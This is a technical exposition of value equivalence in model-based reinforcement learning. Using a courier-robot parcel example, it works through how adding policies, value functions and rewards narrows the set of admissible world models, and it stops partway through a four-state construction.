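# How widening an agent's tasks narrows the world models it can use

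## Models, values and what it means for a model to be good enough

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn from experience to collect as much reward as possible. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of its environment, which it can use to predict the results of its actions before taking them. A perfect model would work for any task, but an agent with few tasks can often plan just as well with a model that is wrong about a great deal, and many different wrong models may work equally well. Each additional task rules out some of them. How fast the set of usable models shrinks, and whether any wrong ones remain, affects what we can infer about a capable agent's knowledge. It also matters for proposals to limit what an AI system knows by limiting what it has to do.

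### The basic quantities

At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities are the environment's dynamics. The agent also receives a numerical reward r(s, a). A reward i steps away is multiplied by γⁱ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s.

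The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from each state onward:

vπ(s) = Eπ[ r(S₀, A₀) + γ r(S₁, A₁) + γ² r(S₂, A₂) + … | S₀ = s ]

The Q-value is the same sum for an agent that starts with a given action and follows π from then on:

Qπ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) vπ(s′), summing over next states s′

An agent with correct Q-values can improve on π, wherever improvement is possible, by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. To compute values in the first place, a planner can use the Bellman operator Tπ, a one-step update. It takes any function v that assigns a number to every state and returns a new one:

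(Tπ v)(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ], summing over actions a and next states s′

Repeated application of Tπ leads to vπ from any starting function.

The agent does not know p or r. It learns approximations p̃ and r̃, and the pair m̃ = (r̃, p̃) is its model. Replacing p and r with p̃ and r̃ in the formula above gives the model's operator, T̃π. An error in the model matters to an agent that plans this way only if it changes the output of T̃π.

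The related term "world model" is looser. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that it is used for predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, and that a model only needs to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. A stricter definition is more useful for questions of accuracy. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation of the transition probabilities whose error on each transition is within a stated bound ε.

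### Why a planner might settle for less than the truth

The usual way to learn a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the model under which the recorded transitions were most probable. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this recovers the true dynamics, but real agents have neither. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that in complex environments the error may stay above zero even with infinite data, because the model lacks the capacity to represent the dynamics. They also report that better predictions often don't lead to higher reward. Maximum likelihood scores a model on how well it predicts everything in the data, including details that don't matter to the task, such as the clouds behind a traffic light.

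Bigger models reduce the shortage of capacity but don't end it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as a program running inside the environment it acts on. Such an environment always has more capacity than any agent within it. The environments in the paper are idealised universal computers, but the physical world plainly resembles them in this respect. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) also starts from the premise that an agent has to ignore whatever is irrelevant to its purposes.

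What counts as irrelevant depends on the planner. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called it "an overkill" to fit a full probabilistic model with no regard to the decision problem, and proposed a training loss that takes the structure of the value function into account. The reasoning is easiest to follow in Farahmand, in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018). In a Bellman update the transition probabilities appear only inside a sum weighted by v. The error that matters for a given state and action is therefore

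| Σ [ p(s′ | s, a) − p̃(s′ | s, a) ] v(s′) |

and this can be zero for two very different sets of probabilities. In the extreme case v is constant, so that all states are equally good, and every model has zero error. A close maximum-likelihood fit does guarantee a small error of this kind, provided v is bounded. The converse fails, and that gap is the room a value-aware learner has to work in.

Nobody knows v in advance, since the purpose of planning is to find it. The 2017 loss measured the model's error for the worst v in a set of candidates, which can be hard to minimise. Farahmand's 2018 version instead uses the estimates produced during planning. Value iteration, a standard planning method, computes a sequence of estimates v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on. Each step requires only that the model give the right expectation of the current estimate, so the learner refits the model at each step for that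 purpose alone.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a general principle in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Farahmand's theory deals with the training problem and its sampling errors, while Grimm and colleagues asked which models would be acceptable, given a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions. They also argued that the principle underlies several earlier successes, among them MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. This is an interpretation, since the designers of those systems had not worked from the principle. *VPFlow* (2026) applies it to goal-reaching learned from recorded data, where a predicted state need only have the right value for the goal and may otherwise differ from the state that really follows.

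### Value equivalence and the parcel example

Let Π be a set of policies and V a set of functions from states to real numbers. Grimm and colleagues call two models, m and m̃, value-equivalent for this choice of Π and V exactly when

Tπ v = T̃π v for every π in Π and every v in V,

where Tπ and T̃π are the Bellman operators of m and m̃. The equality has to hold in every state. The functions in V need not be the value function of any policy, which makes sense because a planner halfway through its work applies the operator to provisional estimates. Usually m is the environment itself. The models that are value-equivalent to it, out of all those the agent can represent, form the admissible set for Π and V. A larger Π or V can only remove models from this set, and large enough ones leave nothing but the true model. A looser relative, proper value equivalence, asks only that the model give each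 policy in Π its correct value function.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of two models that pass the same test. In a deterministic maze where the only reward is for reaching a goal, the best achievable value of a cell is the discount factor γ raised to the power of the cell's distance from the goal, so cells at equal distance have equal value. A model that predicts the agent will move to the wrong one of two such cells still gives the correct value for every Q-value.

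When outcomes are random, a model can differ from the true environment in even more ways and still be good enough. Suppose a courier robot at a customer's door is considering attempting the delivery. The attempt has three possible outcomes: the customer gets the parcel (true probability 0.5, value 10), the robot returns to the depot with it (0.3, value 0), or the robot leaves it with a neighbour (0.2, value 5). The expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 6. If the attempt itself earns no reward and γ is 0.9, the Bellman update for this action gives 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

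Which other probabilities give the same answer? Write t for the probability of the neighbour outcome. The three probabilities must sum to 1 and the expected value must be 6. These are two equations in three unknowns, so one number remains free:

(delivered, depot, neighbour) = (0.6 − t/2, 0.4 − t/2, t)

The expected value is 10 × (0.6 − t/2) + 5t = 6 − 5t + 5t = 6 for any t. Probabilities cannot be negative, so t runs from 0 to 0.8.

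| t | Delivered | Depot | Neighbour | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.2 (the truth) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 6 |

In the last row, the neighbour gets the parcel four times out of five and the robot never returns to the depot with it. This is a poor world model, with an error of 0.6 on one transition, but a planner that evaluates only this action with these three values gets the same result as it would from the true model. The example also holds the reward at its true level. If the model may get rewards wrong as well, reward and transition errors can cancel. For example, a model in which delivery always succeeds but the attempt has a reward of −3.6 again gives −3.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 5.4.

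This freedom is useful when the model's capacity is limited. Suppose the robot's model has a single adjustable number, the probability of delivery, and must split the remainder evenly between the other two outcomes, so it cannot represent the true probabilities. With plentiful data, maximum likelihood correctly sets the probability of delivery to 0.5, which leaves 0.25 for each of the others and gives an expected value of 6.25. Setting it to 7/15, or about 0.467, gives the correct expected value even though all three probabilities are wrong. If waiting until tomorrow is worth 6.1, the robot with the maximum-likelihood model attempts a delivery when it should wait. Grimm and colleagues use a similar one-parameter construction to prove that the maximum-likelihood model can fail to be value-equivalent even when the agent could have represented a model that is.

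Their experiments, all on small problems, support the same conclusion. They gathered transitions with randomly chosen actions, fitted models by each method, and ran the policy derived from each model in the real environment. In Four Rooms (a navigation task) and Catch (a simple game), they artificially capped the complexity of the transition matrix. The value-equivalent models did better in every case, with the largest lead under the tightest caps. They also mostly did better on cart-pole, a pole-balancing task for which the models were neural networks.

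*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a problem with training for value equivalence. Commonly used losses, including MuZero's, sample an outcome from the model and compare its value with a target. If the model is stochastic, the expected loss is the squared error in the expected value plus the variance of the values the model generates, so training favours models with too little variance. In the parcel example, with a target of 6, a delivery has a loss of (10 − 6)² = 16, a return to the depot 36, and the neighbour outcome 1. The model with the lowest expected loss is therefore one in which the neighbour always takes the parcel, but its expected value is 5, so it is outside the admissible set. Voelcker and colleagues correct the model loss by drawing at least two samples from the model, estimating the variance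 and subtracting it. Most such systems use deterministic models, which have no variance to correct.

### Correct values, good choices, altered environments

Value equivalence requires every value the agent computes with its model to match the true value. Grimm and colleagues extend this requirement to more policies and functions. Letcher and colleagues extend it to more reward functions when they ask which models fit an agent's Q-values for many goals at once. In the parcel example, each such requirement is an equation that the three probabilities must satisfy.

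Requiring good choices is a weaker demand on any single occasion. Suppose waiting until tomorrow is now worth 4. The robot should attempt the delivery, and it will do so with any model that puts the expected value of attempting it above 4, including (0.9, 0.1, 0), which puts it at 9. The condition is now an inequality instead of an equation, so the models that satisfy it form a region instead of a line. Because the demand concerns only conduct, it also applies to agents with no explicit model or value estimates to inspect. Richens and colleagues state it for sequences of sub-goals. For every goal that involves at most n sub-goals (n is the goal depth), the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. This is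 a worst-case standard, so an agent that falls short on a single goal fails it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires only good average performance over a set of test goals, and allows randomized policies.

The last kind of demand is that the agent choose well when its environment changes. Suppose the neighbour goes on holiday, so every parcel that would have gone next door returns to the depot instead. The true expected value of an attempt falls to 10 × 0.5 = 5, which is still better than the 4 from waiting. A robot that knows about the holiday and plans with one of the models in the table calculates 10 × (0.6 − t/2) = 6 − 5t. If t is above 0.4, this is less than 4, so the robot waits and loses 1 unit of expected value. Before the holiday, all these models gave the correct value and led to the right choice, but now the value they give depends on t.

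Richens and Everitt's *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) studies demands of this sort. Its agents must keep their regret, the shortfall in expected utility against the best policy, within a bound after each of a large set of interventions on the environment. The holiday is such an intervention, but the theorems don't cover the courier robot because they apply only to decisions that leave the environment unchanged, such as classifying an image. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequential decisions that do affect the environment. In all this work on good choices, the agent knows which goal it has or which intervention has taken place.

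## How each added policy and function removes models

Value equivalence is the easiest of these demands to analyse, because each policy and function it covers adds linear equations that the model must satisfy. Grimm and colleagues (2020) use these equations to work out which added policies and functions remove models, and how many are needed to leave only the true model.

### Longer lists of requirements

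Adding a policy to Π or a function to V gives models more equations to satisfy, so the set of models that satisfy them all can never grow. The true model satisfies every equation by definition, so it always stays in the set, provided the agent can represent it.

Removing all the other models doesn't take every policy and function. In the parcel example, requiring the correct expected value of v = (10, 0, 5) left a line of models, with the truth at t = 0.2:

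(delivered, depot, neighbour) = (0.6 − t/2, 0.4 − t/2, t)

If the model must also give the correct expected value for the function (0, 0, 10), which is worth 10 if the neighbour has the parcel and 0 otherwise, only the true probabilities are left. The true expected value is 10 × 0.2 = 2, and a model on the line gives 10t, so t must be 0.2. The two functions and the rule that probabilities sum to 1 give three equations for three unknowns.

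A different second function, such as 2v + 1, would have removed no models. This function assigns the values (21, 1, 11). Every model on the line gives v an expected value of 6, so it gives 2v + 1 an expected value of 2 × 6 + 1 = 13, which is correct.

### Which additions are redundant

The expected value of a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their expected values. A model that gives the correct expected values for v₁, v₂ and so on therefore also gives the correct expected value for every function of the form β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + …. The set of all these functions is the span of V, and adding a function already in the span removes no models. Adding a constant function also removes none, since any set of probabilities that sums to 1 gives a constant its correct expected value. That is why the "+ 1" made no difference in the parcel example.

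This assumes that the model has the right rewards. Grimm and colleagues state the span result for models that may have wrong rewards too, but their proof treats the whole Bellman update, including the reward, as linear in v. That step is valid only if the rewards match or the weights sum to 1. The earlier model in which delivery always succeeds but the attempt has a reward of −3.6 is a counterexample. It gives the correct update for v, which is 5.4. For 2v the correct update is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, but the model gives −3.6 + 0.9 × 20 = 14.4, so requiring a correct update for 2v as well rules it out. The span result does hold if V includes the zero function, because the Bellman update of that function is just the expected reward, which the model must then get right. The rest of this section takes the rewards as known, as Grimm and colleagues do when they count models.

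Policies are redundant in a similar way. In any state, the Bellman update for a policy is an average of the updates for each action, weighted by the probability that the policy takes it. If a model gives the correct update for always attempting the delivery and for always waiting, it also does so for every mixture of the two, even if the mixture changes from state to state. So with |A| actions, the |A| policies that each always take a single action can stand for the infinitely many that exist.

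Other choices of |A| policies work too, as long as their action probabilities are linearly independent in every state. Suppose one policy attempts the delivery 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, and call their updates U₁ and U₂. The update for always attempting is (5U₁ − U₂)/4, so a model that gets U₁ and U₂ right also gets this update right. One mixed policy would not be enough. Under the 50% policy, for example, a model could overvalue attempting by 1 and undervalue waiting by 1, and the errors would cancel.

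Many agents can't represent every function, which shortens the list of useful requirements further. Suppose an agent's value estimates are always weighted sums of d fixed features of the state. A model that is right about those d features is as good as the true one for any update the agent will compute. For instance, an agent might group states into clusters and give each cluster a single value. Two models that agree on the chance of moving from each state to each cluster are interchangeable for this agent, even if they disagree about which state in the cluster it will reach.

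### Counting the models that remain

There are normally infinitely many admissible models, so we measure the set by its dimension, which is how many numbers we can still choose freely. In the parcel example with one function required, the dimension was 1 because only t was free.

A full table of transition probabilities has one row for each combination of state and action. Each row contains |S| probabilities, where |S| is the number of states, and since they sum to 1, only |S| − 1 of them are free. Without any requirements the dimension is therefore |S||A|(|S| − 1), or 12 for an environment with 3 states and 2 actions. Grimm and colleagues prove that m independent policies and k independent functions leave a dimension of at most

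|S|(|S||A| − mk).

For 3 states, 2 actions and m = 2, the bound is 12, 6 and 0 for k = 1, 2 and 3. Each new function lowers the bound by m|S|, so it lowers it more when there are more policies. Grimm and colleagues suggest that this might help explain the strength of MuZero, the only one of the five systems they compare that uses both many policies and many functions. The systems also differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

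The bound is too generous. At k = 1 it gives 12, which is the dimension before we require anything, although the parcel example shows that one function can already remove a free number from a row. An exact count is not hard to derive. Suppose the policies cover all the actions, so that every row has to be right by itself. The row for state s and action a must then satisfy

Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) = 1, and
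Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) vᵢ(s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) vᵢ(s′) for each i from 1 to k.

These are k + 1 equations in |S| unknowns. If they are independent, they leave |S| − 1 − k free numbers in each row. There are |S||A| rows, so the dimension is

|S||A|(|S| − 1 − k).

With 3 states and 2 actions, the set of remaining models has dimension 6 for k = 1 function and 0 for k = 2. Only the true model remains after |S| − 1 functions, one fewer than the published bound.

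The count assumes that the functions are linearly independent of each other and of the constant function, and that all the true probabilities are positive. Without independence, one of the equations repeats what the others already require. Positive probabilities let us move a little way from the true model in any direction the equations allow without making a probability negative. If some true probabilities are zero, the formula gives only an upper limit. For example, if delivery were certain to succeed, the true expected value of v would be 10. Every other outcome is worth less, so no other model could reach that value, and a single function would leave only the true model.

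The published bound is looser because its proof leaves out the rule that each row sums to 1. It counts the dimension of a larger set, which includes tables that aren't probabilities, so it allows one extra free number per row, or six in this example. When the policies cover all actions and the true probabilities are positive, the bound is exact only if the constant function lies in the span of V, because that function supplies the missing equation. The bound also happens to be right when the agent has to learn the rewards as well, because each row then has one more unknown.

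The bound also needs policies that are independent in every state, but the paper's definition excludes a policy only if the others can reproduce it in all states. Two policies that differ in a single state therefore count as independent. In every other state they behave identically and provide no information about the alternative action, so the model can remain undetermined even where the formula gives zero. Grimm and colleagues evidently meant independence in every state, since their remark that m cannot exceed |A| follows only from that condition.

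When m policies are independent in every state but don't cover all actions, the same reasoning gives an exact dimension of |S|(|A|(|S| − 1) − mk), for k up to |S| − 1. The table compares the counts for 3 states and 2 actions.

| Independent functions (k) | Published bound, 2 policies | Exact, 2 policies | Exact, 1 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
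| 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

With a single policy, the dimension never falls below 6. Adding the third function doesn't change the dimension in either exact column, because two functions and the constant already span every function of the environment's three states.

In these counts, we choose the functions in V freely. An agent's tasks instead supply reward functions, and the values follow from those. Letcher and colleagues solve linear equations of the same form to find which models are consistent with the resulting Q-values.

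### When the agent cannot represent the truth

So far the true model has been among the candidates. If it isn't, adding requirements eventually leaves none. A NeurIPS referee who reviewed Grimm and colleagues' paper asked how this was possible, since the environment is always value-equivalent to itself. The admissible set contains only models that the agent can represent, so it can exclude the environment.

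For the courier robot, two functions are enough to rule out every one-parameter model. The probability of delivery, d, must be 7/15 to give v the correct expected value. The neighbour gets half of the remaining probability, so the expected value of (0, 0, 10) is 5(1 − d). The correct value is 2, which requires d = 0.6. Each function alone allows exactly one model, but no value of d satisfies both.

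The robot can then only look for the least bad model. Grimm and colleagues propose minimising the total error in the Bellman updates, summed over all the required policies and functions. With squared errors and both functions weighted equally, the best d is about 0.508. This model gives an expected value of 6.31 for v instead of 6, and 2.46 for (0, 0, 10) instead of 2. If waiting until tomorrow is worth 6.1, the robot now attempts the delivery when it should wait, although it chose correctly when v was the only requirement. Taking on a new task can therefore harm performance on an old one when an agent's model is limited.

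Even when the set is empty, an approximate solution can still lead to better choices than maximum likelihood. Grimm and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it arrives in state 1. From states 2 and 3 it always goes to state 1. From state 1 it can take action a or action b, and the better action is the one more likely to keep it there. The agent's model has to give states 1 and 3 the same probability after either action, so it can represent b exactly but not a. The value-equivalent learner has to be right about one function, which is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere.

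| Chance of moving from state 1 to states 1, 2, 3 | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Smallest value-equivalence error | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

No allowed model can give action a more than a 0.5 chance of staying in state 1, so the value-equivalent learner has to use 0.5. That is still enough for it to correctly prefer a. The maximum-likelihood agent prefers b and in the long run collects 0.625 per step instead of 0.714, a loss of 12.5%. Yet the maximum-likelihood model of action a is closer to the truth by the usual measure. Its errors on the three transitions add up to 0.6, against 1.0 for the value-equivalent model.

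The damage can be greater when there are many irrelevant details to predict. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) analyses a choice between two options, each of which produces one yes-or-no outcome that determines the reward and d others that don't affect it. The model has only one adjustable probability per option and must use it for all 1 + d outcomes. Maximum likelihood sets this probability to the average frequency across those outcomes, so the irrelevant ones dominate when d is large. Suppose d is 9, option 1 succeeds 80% of the time and its irrelevant outcomes each occur 30% of the time, while for option 2 the figures are 60% and 50%. The fitted probabilities are 0.35 and 0.51, so the agent picks option 2, which is worse. Maximum likelihood gives these values even with unlimited data, although the agent could have used a model with the correct success rate for both options.

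### Experiments with limited models

Examples like these show that value equivalence can do better. Grimm and colleagues ran experiments on Four Rooms, Catch and cart-pole that give some idea of how often it does. In Four Rooms, which has 68 states, the agent moves in one of four directions towards a rewarding square, and 10% of its moves go in a random other direction. In Catch, which has 250 states, it moves a paddle to intercept a falling ball. In cart-pole, five continuous numbers describe the state. Grimm and colleagues collected a million transitions for each problem and repeated the experiments 30 times.

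The caps in Four Rooms and Catch limited the rank of each action's transition matrix. A model of rank 20 behaves as if every move passed through one of 20 intermediate points, and the next state depended only on that point. The caps ranged from 18 to the full 68 in Four Rooms and from 20 to the full 250 in Catch. In cart-pole, they limited the rank of the neural networks' weight matrices. The set Π contained one policy per action, so by the span result it covered all policies, and only the choice of functions varied.

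In one series of runs, V contained the true value functions of between 3 and 40 randomly generated policies, fewer than the 67 that would guarantee a unique model in Four Rooms or the 249 in Catch. Value equivalence won at every setting in this series, but the comparison was not quite even, because Grimm and colleagues computed the value functions from the real environment. This gave the value-equivalent learner information that the other learner lacked and that an agent in practice would not have.

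Another series of runs avoided this problem by taking V from the functions that the agent itself could represent. In Four Rooms these were 10 to 60 clusters of nearby states, and in Catch they were 20 to 250 such clusters. In cart-pole they were randomly initialised neural networks, with five new ones drawn at every training step because a fixed set had to be very large to work well. The value-equivalent models still did better in most settings, sometimes by a wide margin. This result is more convincing because neither learner was given any information about the true values.

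One referee of Grimm and colleagues' paper called the cart-pole comparison unfair because the baseline only minimised the squared error in the predicted next state. In a deterministic system, this is equivalent to maximum likelihood with normal noise of equal variance on each of the five state variables, so the baseline is a reasonable version of the standard method. The referee also objected that the paper did not compare value equivalence with other published methods, and this is harder to answer. The experiments show that the value-equivalence loss beats plain prediction on small problems with models of limited capacity, but they don't show how it compares with other ways of learning compact models.

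*DT²* (2026), which trains simulators to compare policies, adds more recent evidence for the same conclusion. In one experiment, it forces a neural network to compress the state into a single number even though two quantities change independently. One varies widely, while the other is small but determines which policy is best. Simulators trained to minimise squared error used their capacity on the large quantity and identified the best policy in only 20% of runs. Simulators trained with a loss aimed at the decision identified it in every run.

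A shortage of data can have a similar effect to a shortage of capacity. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) compares a decision-aware loss with the energy score, a general measure of how well a predicted distribution fits the outcomes. On an artificial decision task with a fixed model architecture, the decision-aware loss had a clear advantage at 400 training samples, but the advantage shrank as the data grew and had vanished by 12,800. The test used only one random dataset at each size, so the exact point where the advantage vanished is unreliable, but the trend is what one would expect of a model flexible enough to fit the true distribution closely given enough data.

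## Why one reward can leave the model open even when every policy is valued correctly

Value equivalence requires a model to get every Bellman update right, even when the update is applied to an estimate that the planner will soon discard. A planner ultimately needs the value function of each policy it considers, so in 2021 Grimm and colleagues loosened the requirement to cover only the result of many updates. This allows a larger number of inaccurate models, and in some environments a few of them remain even when the model must give the correct value function for every possible policy.

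### From one update to infinitely many

A model belongs to the order-k class for Π and V if k updates in a row give the same result in the model as in the environment:

T̃πᵏ v = Tπᵏ v for every π in Π and every v in V.

With k = 1, this is ordinary value equivalence. A higher order can allow more models, as in the case of an agent in one of two rooms whose only action does nothing and who never receives a reward. Its model wrongly predicts that it changes rooms at every step. One update gives the left room a value of γ v(left) in the environment but γ v(right) in the model. Two updates give γ² v(left) in both, because two steps in the model return the agent to the left room. The model is therefore in the order-2 class for every function v, but not in the order-1 class.

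The two-room model is also in the classes of order 4, 6 and so on. If V contains the updated version of every function in it, multiplying k by a whole number never removes a model from the class. The first k updates turn v into the same function in the model and in the environment. That function is in V, so the next k updates also give the same result in both, as does every later batch of k. Raising k to a number that isn't a multiple of it can remove a model. The two-room model is in the order-2 class but not the order-3 class, because after three steps its agent is in the wrong room again.

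As k grows, repeated updates approach the policy's value function from any starting point, so the choice of V stops mattering. The requirement that remains is proper value equivalence:

ṽπ = vπ for every π in Π,

where ṽπ is the value function of π in the model. In the two-room example both rooms are worth 0, so every model without rewards qualifies, whatever it predicts about the agent's movements.

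We can also state proper value equivalence with a single update. The only function that T̃π leaves unchanged is ṽπ, so the model gives π the correct value function if and only if T̃π vπ = vπ. This is a much weaker requirement than ordinary value equivalence, which, for ten policies and their ten value functions, requires a correct update for all 100 pairs of policy and function. Proper value equivalence requires one only for the ten pairs that match a policy with its own value function.

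### Why correct values are enough for planning

With all policies and all functions, the order-1 class contains at most the true model. Proper value equivalence for all policies can leave several models, but it doesn't matter which of them the agent uses. Let σ be a policy that is optimal in one of these models, and let π be any other policy. Then in every state

vσ = ṽσ ≥ ṽπ = vπ.

The two equalities hold because the model values every policy correctly, and the inequality holds because σ is optimal in the model. So no policy does better than σ in the real environment.

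The model only needs to value deterministic policies correctly. An environment with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, so the same comparison shows that the best deterministic policy in the model is as good as any policy in the environment. The planner might instead return a policy that chooses at random among actions that are equally good in the model. That policy is also safe, because every deterministic policy made up of those actions is optimal in the model and therefore in the environment, and choosing at random among optimal actions doesn't lower a policy's value.

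Grimm and colleagues argue that, without further information about the environment, this list of policies cannot be shorter. If the model is allowed to be wrong about even one deterministic policy, that policy might be the only optimal one. This can happen with a ten-stage lock, where the agent presses one of two buttons at each stage. The correct button leads to the next stage, and the wrong one ends the attempt. The only reward is 1, for pressing the correct button at the last stage. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies.

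Suppose the agent's model is perfect except that it predicts the correct button at stage 1 ends the attempt. The agent never returns to stage 1, so this error can only affect the value of stage 1. The true value there is 0 for every policy except the one that presses all ten correct buttons. The model therefore values 1,023 of the 1,024 policies correctly in every state. But it predicts no reward from either button at stage 1, so a planner that relies on it has no reason to press the correct one.

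### Deterministic and random policies

Requiring correct values only for deterministic policies can admit models that the full set of policies would rule out. Grimm and colleagues give an example with three states, which we can lay out as a corridor numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. The agent can move left or right, and moving into the wall at either end leaves it in place. It earns 1 for moving left from state 1 or state 2, and 0 for every other move. The environment and the model differ only in what happens when the agent moves right from state 2. In the environment it always reaches state 3, but in the model it does so only half the time and otherwise stays in state 2.

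A deterministic policy always makes the same choice in state 2. If it moves left, the error has no effect. If it moves right, the agent can never earn anything from states 2 and 3, so both are worth 0 with or without the error. The error doesn't change the value of state 1 either, because that depends only on whether the agent stays there and collects rewards or leaves for state 2, which is worth 0.

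A random policy can move right from state 2, come back, and then move left, so the length of the detour now affects the value. Suppose a policy moves left in states 1 and 3 but moves left or right with equal probability in state 2. With γ = 0.9, state 2 is worth about 8.40 in the environment and 8.73 in the model, where half the moves to the right waste only one step. So the model is properly value-equivalent for all deterministic policies but not for all policies. The model still leads to the best policy, which is to move left everywhere.

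### A variable that values ignore

Proper value equivalence was meant to let an agent ignore irrelevant details. Grimm and colleagues consider states with two parts, x and y, and a set of policies whose values depend only on x. They prove that some models then satisfy proper value equivalence for these policies but not order-1 equivalence with all functions.

For the courier robot, let x record whether it still has the parcel, and let y be the colour of an electronic billboard across the street. The billboard is red or blue and changes colour with probability 0.2 at each step, whatever the robot does. Each attempt at delivery succeeds with probability 0.5 and earns 10 if it does. After a failure the robot can try again at the next step, and after a success nothing more happens. The expected reward of an attempt is 5, so with γ = 0.9 the value v of always attempting, while the robot has the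 parcel, satisfies

v = 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × v,

which gives v ≈ 9.09 for either colour.

Now let the model predict that the billboard will be red at the next step with some probability q. If the attempt fails, the expected value of the next state is

q × 9.09 + (1 − q) × 9.09 = 9.09,

and q cancels out. The model may predict that the billboard never changes, that it changes at every step, or that it turns red whenever the robot rings the bell. Order-1 equivalence with all functions would rule these models out. For instance, the function that is 1 when the billboard is red and 0 otherwise has an expected value of 0.8 after a red state, but a model with a frozen billboard gives 1.

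This freedom depends on which policies are in Π, because a policy can react to the billboard. If the robot attempts delivery only when the billboard is red, the policy's true value is about 8.59 in a red state and 5.52 in a blue one. In a model where the billboard is frozen, these values become 9.09 and 0, since a robot that starts under a blue billboard would wait forever. Valuing this policy correctly therefore restricts how the billboard can behave in the model.

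If Π contains every policy, all values can be independent of y only when none of the agent's choices affects its value. Suppose the agent's action changes in a single state (x, y). If this changes the value of that state, it changes the value of any other state with the same x by less, because the agent has to reach (x, y) first and the effect is discounted on the way. So if the two values were equal before the change, they are different after it.

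The robot loses nothing by considering only policies that ignore the billboard, since one of them is optimal. But it has to know that the billboard is irrelevant. Further information like this makes it safe to leave some deterministic policies off the list.

### When a change of policy works like a new reward

The billboard example suggests a more general rule about when correct values for all policies identify the dynamics. Take a policy π, and let π′ be the same policy with a different action in one state j. Their value functions differ by

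vπ′(s) − vπ(s) = c × (expected discounted number of visits to j, starting from s and following π),

where c is the same for every s. An extra reward of c for each visit to j would have changed the value function of π in exactly the same way. If the choice in j makes any difference to value, c is not zero, and the second policy provides the same information as a new reward in state j.

Both policies take the same action in every state other than j. In those states, subtracting one Bellman update from the other cancels the immediate reward and leaves an equation whose only unknowns are the transition probabilities. For a given state s and action a, we use a policy that chooses a in s. If each of the other |S| − 1 states has some change of action that would affect the value, we get |S| − 1 such equations, which are independent of each other and of the rule that probabilities sum to 1. Together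 with that rule, they give |S| equations for |S| unknowns, so only the true probabilities satisfy them all.

If this condition holds for every state and action, a single reward is enough to identify the dynamics, provided the model values every deterministic policy correctly. Wrong models remain possible only where some choices make no difference. In the corridor, an agent that always moves right from state 2 earns nothing from state 3 whatever it does there, so valuing the deterministic policies correctly did not determine where the move leads. In the courier example, nothing the robot does after delivery matters, so what the billboard does from then on remains undetermined even if Π contains every policy.

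### One reward, every policy and every discount factor

Letcher and colleagues prove that an agent's Q-values for one reward can fail to identify the dynamics, even when they cover every policy and every discount factor. The discount factor sets how far ahead the agent looks, so these Q-values include both short-sighted and far-sighted evaluations. For any number of states from four upwards, there are environments in which, whatever the reward function, all these Q-values together are consistent with infinitely many models.

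The construction has four states. State 1 is the customer's door, and in states 2, 3 and 4 the parcel is with the customer, at the depot or with the neighbour, respectively. The last three states are absorbing, so once the agent enters one, it stays there forever whatever it does. The agent receives reward rᵢ each time it arrives in state i, and staying in a state counts as arriving there again. One of the actions in state 1 keeps the agent there with probability p₁ and otherwise moves it to one of the other three states with equal probability.

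An absorbing state k is worth rₖ/(1 − γ) under every policy. Arriving there and staying forever is therefore worth rₖ + γ rₖ/(1 − γ), which is again rₖ/(1 − γ). The Q-value of the action in state 1 is

p₁ (r₁ + γ v(1)) + (p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + p₄r₄)/(1 − γ),

where v(1) is the value of state 1 under the policy in question. A model with the correct p₁ and the correct sum p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + p₄r₄ therefore gives the correct Q-value, even if p₂, p₃ and p₄ are all wrong. To find such a model, add a small multiple of

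Δ = (0, r₃ − r₄, r₄ − r₂, r₂ − r₃)

to the true probabilities. The entries of Δ sum to zero, so the new probabilities still sum to 1. The change in the reward sum is a multiple of

r₂(r₃ − r₄) + r₃(r₄ − r₂) + r₄(r₂ − r₃) = 0.

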